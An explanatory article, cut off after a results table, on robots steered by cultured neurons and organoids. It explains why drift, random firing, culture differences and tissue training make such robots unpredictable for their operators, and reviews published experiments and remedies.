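# Unpredictable behaviour in robots with living neural controllers, and the risk to their operators

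## How living tissue controls a robot

A living controller is nerve tissue whose activity determines some of what a robot does. The tissue can be a network of neurons grown in a dish on top of electrodes, or the nervous system of a whole animal, as in cyborg insects, which are live insects fitted with electronics that stimulate them to influence where they go. Researchers have been connecting dish-grown neurons to small robots since at least 2002. Some want to watch nerve cells learn while connected to a body they can act with. Others hope to build controllers that adapt faster and use less power than conventional computers.

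The living tissue keeps changing while it controls the robot, so a robot that behaved well in testing may behave differently a week later, even if nobody has changed its software. This is a safety risk for the robot's operators, meaning anyone who directs it, supervises it or works within its reach, such as a surgeon, therapist or rescuer.

### Neurons, cultures and electrode arrays

A neuron is a cell that signals with electricity. When it is resting, the voltage inside it is about 75 millivolts lower than outside, according to *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a full spike, a brief pulse that travels along its output fibre towards other cells; otherwise it doesn't fire.

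The fibre meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse. A spike arriving there releases a chemical that shifts the second cell's voltage. The amount released depends on the past firing of both cells, so connections grow stronger or weaker with use. Plasticity is any lasting change in how neurons respond that is caused by their own activity or by stimulation. Neuroscientists think that memory and learning depend on it.

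Neurons taken from a rat or mouse embryo and separated from one another form new synapses in a dish. Researchers can also grow human neurons from stem cells made from ordinary body cells. A culture is a network of neurons grown in a dish, usually in a thin layer on electrodes. An organoid is a three-dimensional cluster of neural tissue, also grown from stem cells and typically a few millimetres across. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while the cultures that have steered robots or played computer games have between thousands and hundreds of thousands.

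An electrode array connects the tissue to the robot. This chip both stimulates neurons and records their electrical activity. It stimulates them by sending a small negative pulse into the fluid around the cells. The pulse lowers the voltage outside the membrane, which has the same effect as raising the voltage inside, and nearby neurons may fire. Each electrode also records the voltage changes around it. It usually picks up the summed activity of several cells, so a chip with 60 electrodes gives only a coarse picture of a network of many thousands of neurons.

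The cells also need life support, which Kagan (2025) lists as standard hardware alongside the recording and stimulating equipment. Pumps bring nutrients and remove waste, and the enclosure holds the temperature steady and keeps germs out. By 2023, Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells such systems, had kept a culture alive for at most about 12 months, according to New Atlas' *'Brain-in-a-jar' biocomputers can now learn to control robots*.

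### One control step

Chen and colleagues describe the robot's behaviour as a chain of short loops, each running from a sensor reading to a movement. A two-wheeled robot from the Shenyang Institute of Automation in China is a good example because *A Novel Robot System Integrating Biological and Mechanical Intelligence* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2016) gives its exact rules. The robot, controlled by a culture of rat neurons on a 60-electrode array, had to find an object in the middle of an arena.

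The sensor reading came from a camera that filmed both the robot and the object. A conventional computer worked out from the picture whether the object lay to the robot's left or right. The encoder, the rule that turns sensor readings into electrical stimulation, was very simple. Li and colleagues signalled "left" with two pulses, 50 milliseconds apart, at one chosen place on the array, and "right" with the same two pulses at another.

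Neurons near the stimulated electrode then fired and set off others, and activity spread along whatever paths the culture had grown. The researchers had divided the culture into four connected compartments but had not laid out the paths inside them, so they had to find these by trial. Before the run, they stimulated candidate electrodes one after another, every 30 seconds, until at least two set the network firing, looking for electrodes that produced different patterns. They then noted which region reacted most strongly to each electrode and named those regions the left and right output areas.

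The decoder, the rule that turns recorded neural activity into a robot command, counted spikes for one second after the pulses. If the left output area fired at least 80 more spikes per second than the rest of the culture, the robot turned left. It turned right if the right output area did the same. Otherwise, the robot stopped.

As the robot moved, the object's position relative to it changed, which changed the next camera reading and the next stimulation. This is called a closed loop, because the robot's actions affect what the tissue senses next. Many experimenters also add a training signal. When Li's robot turned the wrong way, the stimulator sent pulses into the input area for one second, at 20 per second, because such stimulation can change synapses. Other groups send training signals less often. In the work UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes, organoids had to keep a pole upright, and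 a training signal came only after an attempt had ended, and only if average performance over the last five attempts was no better than over the last twenty. A learning algorithm on an ordinary computer chose which neurons received the signal.

Li's culture needed at least 20 seconds between stimulations, which allows no more than about 30 decisions in a ten-minute run. Other robots have reacted far faster. Chen and colleagues note that designers can shorten the delay by running sensing and movement at the same time.

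### The same step as a formula

Written compactly, the control step is

y = d(b(e(x); θ))

Here x is the sensor reading, e the encoder, b the tissue, d the decoder and y the command that reaches the robot. The tissue's state, θ (theta), is how strong each synapse is, which cells are alive and what they were doing a moment ago.

The encoder and decoder are software, and in the simplest designs they change only when someone edits them. But θ changes during use, because both stimulation and the culture's spontaneous firing can alter it. The same x may therefore produce a different y when it occurs again.

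A small change in the firing of Li's culture can change what the robot does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the object is on the left, and the culture's left output area fires 150 spikes per second while the rest fires 50. The difference of 100 exceeds the threshold of 80, so the robot turns left. Some days later, the same two pulses produce 120 and 50 spikes per second. The difference is only 70, so the robot stops, even though its camera, program and wheels are working correctly.

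Drift is any change over time in the response to the same input, whether or not anyone intended it. Some drift is welcome. Li and colleagues' robot turned correctly more often as training went on, ending above 80% in both directions against a chance level of 33%. They attribute the improvement to plasticity in the culture, but they also adjusted the robot's speed, its turning angle and a colour setting between runs, which may explain part of it. Task-aligned adaptation is change in the tissue that improves the robot's performance of its assigned task. Even with this kind of change, the operator is using a robot that differs from the one that was tested.

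The parts of θ also change on very different timescales. Chen and colleagues report experiments in which activity after a stimulus carried a trace of it for up to a second, while changes in synapses preserved the trace for longer. In the first rat-neuron robot, some stimuli changed the cells for several days. A short test before each use would detect only some of these changes.

### What has been built

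Steve Potter at the Georgia Institute of Technology built that first robot. MIT Technology Review's *Rat-Brained Robot* (2002) describes a cylinder the size of a coffee mug that slid around a pen about a metre across on an apparently chaotic path. Its controller, thousands of rat neurons on a chip with 60 electrodes, was a few feet away and exchanged data with it through a computer. Light sensors on the robot picked up infrared signals from the border of the pen, and the computer turned these into pulses for the cells. The cells' activity then drove the motors. The loop took less than a tenth of a second. Potter was looking for signs of learning, and the robot had no task to perform.

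Later wheeled robots had tasks but were not very good at them at first. According to Gawrylewski's *A robot with a real brain*, Gordon, a robot presented by the University of Reading in the UK, moved only under the direction of 50,000 to 100,000 rat neurons. Li and colleagues collected turning scores from two earlier projects: 67% correct where guessing would give 50%, and 43% where guessing would give 25%. They also point out that some earlier projects used both neurons and algorithms as the controller, which makes it hard to tell what the neurons contributed.

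In 2024 a team led from Tianjin University in China announced MetaBOC, open-source software that connects organoids to electronic devices. The organoids sit on a chip, and AI algorithms handle the exchange of signals between them and a computer. The team's pictures of a pink, exposed organoid on top of a robot's body are mock-ups, according to New Atlas, and the team labelled them as diagrams of future applications. The team says that an organoid connected through MetaBOC can learn to drive a robot, avoid obstacles, track targets and grasp objects, and Popular Science's *Lab-grown human brain tissue used to control robot* repeats most of that list. New Atlas gives no number of trials or success rate for any of these tasks, so the claim is hard to compare with Li's percentages.

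In August 2025, an organoid at the University of California San Diego changed the course of a robot dog through a single, narrow reflex. According to WATTBA's *Gekweekte menselijke zenuwcellen op een chip sturen een robothond naar een doel* (2026), the tissue received a stimulus when the robot detected an obstacle, and the tissue's response made the robot veer off within 50 milliseconds.

The best-known example is now the robot dog that Cortical Labs presented in October 2026. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that human neurons on a chip directed it to a target on a simple map. The neurons controlled much less of the machine than headlines about a dog with a human brain suggest. *Des scientifiques ont connecté des neurones humains à un chien robot* (Coirault, 2026) says that they were in a box a few metres from the dog and determined its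 direction of travel. *Un chien robot guidé par des neurones humains vivants* (Adrien, 2026) adds that a program analyses the cells' reactions and converts them into movement commands, and that the system still relies largely on conventional electronics.

The company's statements fit this division of labour. Brett Kagan, a co-founder of Cortical Labs, told Nield that robots are already very capable at physical control, and that the open problem is "determining where and when to do actions". This probably means that the neurons influenced where the dog went, while ordinary control software moved its legs and kept it upright. The software's role is an inference, since Kagan speaks of robots in general and does not explain how this dog walks. The company's accompanying research paper does not settle the question either. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) studied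 navigation in a simulated grid and mention robot control as a future use.

Even the choice of direction needs to be tested, because a capable decoder can end up making the choice credited to the neurons. R&D World, a trade magazine, raised this concern about an earlier Cortical Labs demonstration in which neurons played the shooter game Doom. The decoder was a trainable program, and its developer had to keep working to stop it from beating the game on its own. The published code includes settings that replace the decoder's output with random values or zeros, so that an experimenter can measure what each part contributes. Nield reports no such comparison for the dog. The comparison would also matter for safety, because if the neurons contribute little, their drift will do little harm, and ordinary software testing covers most of the robot.

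No published work reports a medical robot in use with a living controller. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes research testbeds and calls the technology "still in its infancy". The medical benefits it discusses come from other uses, such as testing treatments for brain disease on tissue in a dish. Conclusions about surgeons and therapists therefore rest partly on engineering experience with other adaptive machines. The direct evidence comes from laboratory demonstrations like those above and from rescue prototypes built around animals.

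### Tissue and its imitations

Living controllers are easy to confuse with brain-machine interfaces, which connect a device to a person's own nervous system, usually to restore movement or another lost function. In a brain-machine interface, the nerve tissue belongs to the user, who can also say when something feels wrong.

The other is software or hardware that imitates neurons. The artificial neural networks behind today's AI borrow loosely from the brain. Spiking neural networks copy it more closely by passing brief pulses between simulated cells, and neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi build similar behaviour into silicon. The Robot Report's *IntuiCell augments off the shelf quadruped with a 'digital nervous system'* (2025) describes a robot dog that sounds much like the Cortical Labs one but contains no living cells. In an interview with NCM, a museum in Melbourne, Kagan called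 AI "software inspired by the brain" and said Cortical Labs' product is real brain cells working with computers.

This difference matters when testing the robot. Learning software can also change during use, but an engineer can freeze it, copy it, restore an earlier version and run the same input through it repeatedly. Nobody can save a copy of θ. The electrodes record only part of it, and each test may change it by stimulating the tissue.

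### Unpredictability and risk

Unpredictability is error in forecasting what the robot will do, while risk is the chance and severity of harm. The two often rise together, but either can be high while the other is low. The next move of Potter's robot would have been hard to predict, but the robot was the size of a coffee mug and kept in a small pen, so it could hardly have hurt anyone. A factory arm that swings through the same arc every ten seconds is predictable, but it can kill a person who stands in the way.

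A robot can perform badly and still be perfectly predictable, for example if it always turns the wrong way. An operator can also forecast a robot badly after it improves, say from 60% correct turns to 80%, if they still expect its old behaviour. Even a forecast that is right on average may not help much with a particular turn. Someone who knows that a robot turns correctly four times in five, and predicts a correct turn every time, will still be wrong about one time in five.

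The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how much force the robot can apply, where people are standing and what they were relying on it to do. Li's decoder stopped the robot whenever the culture's response was too weak to read. This rule didn't make the robot easier to predict, since it added a third possible outcome, but a stopped robot is harmless in a laboratory arena. If a robot were helping a patient down stairs, an unexpected stop could be the most dangerous command.

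## Why the same signal draws different responses, and how far this can be reduced

The same stimulation can produce a different command on another occasion for four main reasons. Neurons fire partly at random. The network may have been in a different state when the signal arrived. The robot may have a new culture, which will differ from the old one even if technicians prepared both in the same way. And tissue changes as it ages, runs short of nutrients or begins to die. These causes often act together, but they need different remedies. Counting more spikes, for example, reduces the effect of random firing but not the effect of ageing.

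### Random firing

A neuron whose voltage is close to the threshold may fire after one pulse but not after an identical one. Experimenters therefore repeat each stimulus many times. In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) delivered every pattern more than 20 times to mouse neurons on a chip with 4,096 electrodes, then fitted a decoder to recognise the pattern from the spikes. On a single day, the decoder correctly identified which of four points they had stimulated 98% of the time, and which of four bars 92% of the time. For ten shapes like the digits on an electronic clock, its accuracy was about 71%, compared with 12% by chance.

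Random firing accounts for at most the remaining 29% in the digit task. Some of those errors probably come from changes in the network's state, and others from overlap between the digits' shapes on the chip. The digits 1 and 7, which use fewer electrodes and overlap less with the rest, gave the best results. Large groups of neurons are also steadier than single cells. *Biological neurons act as generalization filters in reservoir computing* (2022), a study of rat neurons, describes population responses as relatively robust despite the randomness of each cell.

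An invented example shows how much counting more spikes can help a decoder. Suppose the decoder compares two regions of a culture and acts on whichever fires more. After a certain signal, the correct region averages 12 spikes and the wrong one 9. Suppose the two counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random around a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its average, so the difference between the counts has a variance of 12 + 9 = 21. Its standard deviation is therefore about 4.6, which is larger than its average of 3. If it breaks ties by coin toss, the decoder picks the wrong region about a quarter of the time.

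Counting for four times as long raises the averages to 48 and 36. The gap is now 12, four times as large, but the standard deviation has only doubled, to about 9.2. The wrong region wins about a tenth of the time. For a count k times as long as the first, the error is roughly

error ≈ Φ(−3√k / √21)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets.

Counting for longer delays the robot's reaction. If the first count took one second, the longer one takes four, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels two metres before it reacts instead of half a metre.

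Counting spikes for longer doesn't correct for drift, because drift changes the averages themselves. If both regions average 10.5 spikes after some weeks, the decoder is right only half the time, however long it counts. If the averages have swapped, so that the correct region averages 9 spikes and the wrong one 12, the decoder is wrong about three times in four with the short count and nine times in ten with the long one. The longer count produces more errors because it measures the averages more precisely, while the decoder still uses the old rule for which should be larger.

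In real cultures, later spikes can be less useful than early ones. When Ciampi and colleagues lengthened the counting window from 5 to 50 milliseconds, accuracy fell. They explain that spikes in the first few milliseconds mainly reflect neurons directly connected to the stimulated electrodes, while later spikes increasingly reflect the network's own activity. A decoder could instead repeat the stimulus and add up the early spikes, but this experiment left 10 seconds between stimuli so that the culture could settle. At that spacing, presenting the stimulus four times would add half a minute to each decision.

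### The state of the network

Cultures are active even without stimulation. Every so often, a spontaneous burst of spikes spreads through much of the network, and a signal that arrives just afterwards gets a weaker response.

Nieus, D'Andrea and colleagues measured this effect in five 24-day-old cultures of neurons from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory (*State-dependent representation of stimulus-evoked activity in high-density recordings of neural cultures*, 2018). They stimulated each culture at eight places in random order, one pulse every five seconds, with 60 pulses per place. Pulses that arrived less than about half a second after a burst drew weaker and less precisely located responses. Pulses that arrived later set off several successive waves of spikes.

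The researchers then measured how much the response revealed about which place they had stimulated. Identifying one of eight equally likely places takes three bits of information. The network's total firing in the first 100 milliseconds provided 0.29 bits on average. Including the time since the last burst in the analysis raised this to 0.44 bits, a gain of 51%. The researchers tried six other descriptions of the network's state, such as its average firing rate, but none added anything beyond the time since the last burst.

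This helps a robot's designer, because the chip can record a burst as it happens. The decoder could interpret the response differently after a recent burst, or the encoder could wait half a second before sending the signal. Neither step would make the response fully reliable. Even 0.44 bits is far below three, although total firing is a crude measure because it ignores which neurons fired. Nieus and colleagues found that a few neurons carried most of the information.

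Stimulation can also change the neural network's state. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) describes repeated-stimulation depression, in which the response weakens when the same stimulus keeps coming. If a robot meets the same obstacle many times in a row, its neural controller could therefore respond more weakly than it did in a test with long rests between stimuli.

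### Differences between cultures made the same way

The largest set of measurements comes from Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with Living Neurons*. They grew motor neurons, which normally drive muscles, from mouse stem cells they had modified to respond to blue light. They recorded the spontaneous activity of more than 500 identically prepared samples for at least five minutes each, and sorted the samples into four types.

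| Type | Share of samples | Spontaneous activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7% | Scattered spikes with no common rhythm |
| B | 32% | Bursts about 10 seconds apart, with single spikes between them |
| C | 44% | Bursts about 1 second apart, with single spikes between them |
| D | 17% | Short, regular bursts with few spikes between them |

The type of culture made a large difference to performance. The researchers flashed between one and ten light pulses at each culture within a second, and a decoder estimated the number from the activity that followed. In the first hours, type C averaged about 80%, with type D close behind, while type B did moderately well and type A did badly. The best samples of any type approached 95%. Kim and colleagues think type B was held back because its bursts lasted longer than the one-second input. If so, the same tissue might suit a slower task.

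Two cultures can also have similar accuracy without being interchangeable. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025), in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, sent identical signals to three human organoids and decoded 59%, 62% and 67% of letters correctly. Each response had its own pattern, and a stronger signal at one electrode did not always produce a stronger response there. A technician who replaced a robot's organoid with another of equal accuracy would still have to refit the decoder.

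### Drift, ageing and death

Ciampi and colleagues tested their cultures on three days, so we can compare a decoder fitted on the day of use with one fitted earlier. They used three replicates (separately grown samples of the same kind of culture) and the clock digits described above.

| Day of test | Decoder fitted the same day | Decoder fitted on day 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72% | – |
| 2 | 73% | 46% |
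| 3 | 69% | 37% |

The tissue still gave distinguishable responses on day 3, but the old decoder misread most of them. The day-1 decoder combined data from all three replicates, while each same-day decoder served only one, which may explain part of the gap between them. The further fall in accuracy on day 3 points to drift, though results varied widely between sessions.

Neuroscientists see something similar in living brains. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as gradual change in how individual neurons encode the same thing while the animal's behaviour stays the same. This can take minutes or weeks, but the information in a large population of neurons often remains relatively stable, and other neurons in the brain may still be able to decode it. A decoder fitted on day 1 and left unchanged cannot adjust to the drift unless someone refits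 it.

Kim and colleagues found a faster and more serious decline. After an hour of training with 3,600 inputs, they left the decoder unchanged and tested it in 47 short rounds over 12 hours. Accuracy peaked in the first hour or two and then fell in cultures of every type. About two hours after training, different inputs still produced clearly different activity. By about four hours the responses overlapped, so even a newly fitted decoder would probably have performed poorly. The researchers list possible causes, including synaptic fatigue, plasticity and damage from overexcitation, but don't know which were responsible.

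The heavier stimulation may help explain why this decline took hours rather than days. Kim's cultures received an input every second during training, while Ciampi's had ten seconds of rest between stimuli. The cells and the method of stimulation also differed, so this is a guess. Neither group's cultures moved a robot, and an engineer can't use these figures to predict how long a particular machine would remain accurate. But they suggest that a machine that passes a check in the morning might be inaccurate by the afternoon.

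Food supply also causes responses to change. *Information encoding and decoding in in-vitro neural networks on micro electrode arrays* (2024) reports that activity rose and fell with feeding days. In its control condition, the number of spikes after a test stimulus differed significantly between two days in five of six wells, the small chambers that hold the cultures. Neurons in a dish depend on the nutrients left in the fluid around them, whereas a brain can send more blood to active neurons.

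A fault in the life support could produce larger changes. Cooling slows the chemistry of nerve cells, an infection can kill a whole culture, and dying cells leave gaps in signal paths. Some of these failures would be easy to notice because the tissue stops firing. Partial damage is harder to detect because a weakened network may still fire enough for the decoder to issue a command.

How long tissue lasts depends on its type and care. Kim and colleagues report that their cultures last for weeks. According to Liu and colleagues, organoids on the platform they used can remain electrically active for up to about 100 days under favourable conditions. Cortical Labs' tissue had lasted up to about 12 months by 2023. Neurons need part of this time to grow, so Ciampi and colleagues waited at least three weeks after placing them on the chip before stimulating them.

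A decoder can go out of date long before the tissue dies. Replacing the tissue gets around its limited lifespan, but the new culture will respond differently from the old one.

### Fitting only the readout

The simplest remedy is to leave the tissue untrained and fit only the readout, the part of the decoder that assigns a meaning to the spikes. Researchers call this reservoir computing, where the tissue is the "reservoir", a fixed but complicated network that turns each input into a distinctive pattern of activity. Ciampi's and Kim's decoders both work this way.

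The calculation is usually a weighted sum. If r₁ to rₙ are the spike counts at n electrodes, the score for each possible answer c is

score(c) = w(c,1)·r₁ + w(c,2)·r₂ + … + w(c,n)·rₙ

and the decoder chooses the answer with the highest score. To set the weights w, the researchers deliver many inputs whose correct answers they know, and an ordinary computer adjusts the weights until the scores match those answers. Nobody has to know how the neurons connect.

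This avoids some of the unpredictability of training the tissue itself with electrical feedback, a method that *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) also describes. The weights are ordinary numbers that an engineer can store, inspect and restore. But the mathematics assumes that the reservoir's inner connections stay fixed, and in living tissue they change. In the previous section's formula, the engineer fits d to the tissue's state θ on a particular day, but θ changes afterwards.

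Refitting every day kept Ciampi's decoder near 70%, but each refit takes more than half an hour (ten digits, at least 20 repetitions of each, 10 seconds per stimulus), and the robot can't do its job during that time. Refitting also changes the decoder's weights, so earlier safety tests no longer apply exactly to the machine in use.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. Ciampi and colleagues shuffled the trials from a session, fitted the decoder to four fifths of them and tested it on the rest, so the test trials came from the same period as the fitting trials. Such a score applies to a robot that has just been recalibrated. Measuring how quickly the decoder goes out of date requires a test on later data, like their comparison across days.

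### Correcting the readout in real time

If a readout goes out of date, one response is to keep fitting it continuously. Yuki Sono, Hideaki Yamamoto and colleagues tried this with rat neurons in a March 2026 study in the journal PNAS. Their system had to produce a signal that changed over time, such as a smooth wave. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train living rat neurons to perform real-time AI computations*, a readout turned the neurons' activity into an output, which the equipment fed back to the neurons as stimulation about three times a second. An algorithm called FORCE continuously compared the output with the target and adjusted the readout's weights to reduce the error.

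Neurons that grow freely in a dish tend to fire together, which leaves the readout with many copies of the same signal. The researchers confined the cells to 128 tiny wells joined by narrow channels, and the average correlation between neurons fell from 0.45 to about 0.11 or 0.12, where 1 means perfectly matched firing. The unconfined cultures learned none of the targets, while the confined ones produced waves with periods of 4 to 30 seconds and approximated the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic path from a simple model of weather. The study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Wetware AI*, calls this control over growth the key to avoiding excessive synchrony.

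For now, the network's good performance depends heavily on continuous correction. When the researchers switched it off, the error rose in 99% of trials. Tohoku University's *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations* adds that the network could continue a trained signal on its own under suitable conditions, and that the team wants to improve its stability after training.

A robot at work rarely has such a correction. The algorithm needs the right output at every moment, and a computer that already had the right movement could send it to the motors without the neurons. The method could still help with tasks where the movement can be checked soon afterwards, for instance by measuring the robot's actual position. Experimenters can also adjust the stimulation to keep the response steady, but this adds another feedback loop, which could become unstable.

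### Steadying the bursts and transferring a readout

Kim and colleagues acted on the network's state more directly, using a method they call chaos control. Their most useful cultures had near-chaotic activity, in which small differences can grow quickly. The team added a background light that rose and fell once per second, at a tenth of the strength of the input flashes. This shifted the timing of the bursts to match the inputs, so each input arrived at a similar point in the network's cycle.

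With the background light, a fixed decoder stayed above 60% accuracy for about six hours, up to 3.5 times as long as without it. Five hours after training, accuracy was about 2.5 times as high as without the light. After about six hours the cultures gradually stopped responding to rapid flashes, which the researchers regard as a biological failure that their algorithm can't fix. Chaos control slowed the loss of accuracy, but the decoder was still useful for less than a day.

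The same study offers a quicker way to prepare a replacement culture. The researchers call it knowledge transplant, although the thing they move is the readout and not any tissue:

1. They choose an "expert" culture and a new "student" culture of the same type.
2. They train the expert's readout fully and map the typical paths of the expert's activity.
3. They give the student a small set of inputs and map its activity in the same way.
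4. They calculate a transformation, T, that lines up the student's map with the expert's.
5. They reverse that transformation to convert the expert's weights for use with the student: W(student) = T⁻¹ W(expert).

The readout can then continue training on the student's own responses. Within about 10 minutes, transplanted readouts had passed the best accuracy of readouts trained from scratch. After an hour they were about 20% above it, and training took 80% less time.

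Transfer from an expert culture to a student is useful because the tissue has to be replaced every few weeks. But the demonstration covered only types C and D, about 61% of the samples, and its experts came from the top performers. The task was recognising light patterns, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a robot whose movements change its next input. The transfer also doesn't copy θ, so two cultures with closely matched activity may still drift differently afterwards. A safety test of the expert therefore can't replace a test of the student.

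### Pooling several organoids

Another remedy is to read several cultures at once. If three separate cultures in the invented example each average 12 spikes in the correct region and 9 in the wrong one, adding their counts has the same effect as counting one culture for three times as long. If their random firing is independent, the error falls from about 26% to about 13% without extra delay.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of this idea in the Braille study, published in a journal in October 2026. A robotic arm slid a touch sensor over the 26 raised letters, ten times at each of five depths, and software converted the 1,300 recordings into pulses. The decoder counted spikes at each organoid's eight electrodes for half a second, and an ordinary classifier predicted the letter from the counts. Combining the 24 counts from all three organoids gave 83% accuracy, compared with 67% for the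 best single organoid and about 4% for guessing.

Tianyi Liu told Ferreira, for *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough* (2026), that the team doesn't know exactly why using three organoids improved the results, but suspects that they respond in similar but not identical ways and so add different details. The paper also notes that a classifier often separates examples more easily when it has more numbers. Recording from 24 electrodes on a single organoid would help show how much of the gain came from having three.

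The researchers also tested whether pooling protects against faults. They corrupted four channels of the recorded data in several ways, for example by setting some counts to zero. Accuracy fell by 2.1% to 26.5% with one organoid, and by 0.8% to 18.1% with three. Four channels are half of the data from one organoid but only a sixth of the data from three, so some of the larger group's apparent resilience comes from having a smaller share of its data corrupted. The researchers also applied the corruption in software, after the tissue had responded.

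### Why pooled tissue can fail together

Pooling works best when the pieces of tissue make different mistakes. In the Braille experiment, all three organoids sat on the same electrode array, and the platform kept its organoids alive with a continuous flow of fluid. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes such platforms as combining automated fluid control with continuous environmental regulation for large numbers of organoids. A blocked pump, a failed heater or contaminated fluid could therefore affect every organoid in the group. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a failure, so this concern is based on how the equipment works and on engineering experience with backup systems that share a power supply.

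A simple vote shows what sharing could cost. Suppose that each of three cultures chooses the wrong direction a quarter of the time and the robot follows the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together about 16% of the time:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16

If every error comes from a shared cause, all three cultures are wrong at once and the error rate stays at 25%. Real systems would probably fall between this case and fully independent errors, and the accuracy of each culture alone is not enough to work out where.

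Shared failures are also harder to notice. A monitor that compares the cultures could raise an alarm when one differs from the other two, but it would not detect a fault if the same warm fluid had shifted all three in the same direction. Separate pumps and heaters would remove some common causes, and staggered feeding would keep the cultures from all changing on the same day. The sensor and encoder would also need attention. Liu's three organoids received the same encoded signal, so a faulty touch sensor would have given all three the wrong input, however healthy the tissue was.

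## When the tissue learns something other than the task

Fitting a new readout leaves the tissue untrained. Many designers want to train it too, by stimulating it after each action so that its connections come to suit the task. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes this approach as more flexible than a fitted readout and more promising for tasks that keep changing. Training the tissue also adds a source of unpredictability, because the stimulation can worsen its responses instead of improving them.

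### Teaching with electrical pulses

The best-known method comes from DishBrain, a system in which mouse or human neurons on a chip moved the paddle in a simplified game of Pong. After each hit, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) stimulated the cells through all the electrodes at once, at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After each miss, they gave the cells four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses per second and restarted the ball in a random direction.

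The reasoning comes from the free energy principle, a theory associated with Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. In this theory, a self-organising system changes in ways that make its inputs less surprising. If misses bring disorder and hits bring order, the network should settle into firing patterns that produce hits.

A simpler mechanism might give the same result. Rapid pulses just after a response may strengthen the connections that produced it, while scattered pulses may disturb them. DishBrain's two signals differed in speed, length and orderliness, so we can't tell from the game scores alone which difference mattered.

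Either way, the tissue has no representation of the designer's goal. Zhou and colleagues, whose 2026 navigation study is the largest test of this kind of teaching, describe the tissue's changes with a separate formula. In simplified form it is

θ(t+1) = g(i(t), θ(t))

Here θ is the state of the tissue, as before, and i is whatever has just acted on it. That can be a feedback pulse, the network's own firing, or nothing, since cultures also change spontaneously. The task score affects the tissue only by determining which pulses arrive. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, makes a similar point in UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), saying that the organoids trained there have "no goals to pursue".

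The feedback pulses also don't single out which connections, in a network of many thousands of cells, were responsible for a decision. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. *Beyond Silicon* lists weak control over credit assignment among the drawbacks of this kind of training, along with modest reproducibility from one culture to another.

A culture could therefore reduce the disorderly feedback without doing the task as intended. In Pong, a paddle parked in one corner would return some balls without tracking any. Kagan and colleagues checked for this and found that sessions with more long rallies also had fewer missed serves, which suggests that the cultures weren't relying on a fixed position.

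Training the tissue can also conflict with a fitted decoder. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) describes a system for recognising handwritten digits. The system first fits a decoder to the culture's responses, then gives the culture feedback at 100 pulses per second for right answers and 5 for wrong ones. This feedback is meant to change the responses, so even a useful change in the tissue could mean that the decoder no longer fits them.

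### The Cortical Labs and Honda study

Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, tested how much the details of stimulation matter. Their 26 cultures of human neurons steered a simulated agent around a six-by-six grid, looking for "food" that gave off a simulated odour. At each step the agent could move forward, turn left or turn right.

The encoder turned the direction of the strongest odour into a pulse rate. In one of the better settings, 4 pulses per second meant left, 22 meant straight ahead and 40 meant right or behind. All these pulses entered through the same electrodes in the middle of the chip. The decoder compared three regions at equal distances from the middle, one for each action, and chose the one that was most active relative to its usual level. To do well, a culture had to respond to each pulse rate in a different region.

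The culture received five orderly bursts at 100 pulses per second after a step that increased the odour or reached the food, and random pulses after any other step. With the best settings, each decision took two to four seconds and the feedback twice as long, so a full step lasted 6 to 12 seconds.

The researchers varied six features of the stimulation, including its strength, pulse length and speed, which gave 1,296 combinations. Testing took over 4,000 hours. After a first round, they kept 64 combinations for longer trials, and 12 of these produced consistent learning.

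Twelve out of 1,296 is less than 1%, but this probably understates how many settings can work, because the first round gave each culture only 30 steps. In the longer trials, which had five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests, improvement appeared only from the third episode, so a setting that produced slow learning could have failed the first round.

Still, small differences in current mattered. All 12 successful settings used 2.5 microamps, although settings with 2.0 microamps had also reached the longer trials. An ageing electrode that delivered a fifth less current could therefore move a culture from a setting where it learns the task to one where it may not. This is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test electrode ageing.

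### Checking that the cells made the difference

The encoder, decoder and feedback rules stayed fixed throughout each trial, so the researchers attribute changes in behaviour to the tissue. The one exception was that the decoder measured each region's usual activity again before every episode. This might correct for some drift, but the decoder couldn't learn from it which region should respond to which rhythm.

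One of several controls used to test the cells' contribution replaced live responses with recordings of a culture's spontaneous activity. The best live cultures earned 3.6 times as much reward as this control in a single 150-step run, and 5.6 times as much in the five-episode version.

A second control ran the game on chips with nutrient fluid but no neurons. A third re-decoded the recordings from the most successful trials with the three regions assigned to the wrong actions. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the decoded action matched the correct one. Guessing would give 33%.

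| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best 1% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Best 1%, regions shuffled | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
| Fluid without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

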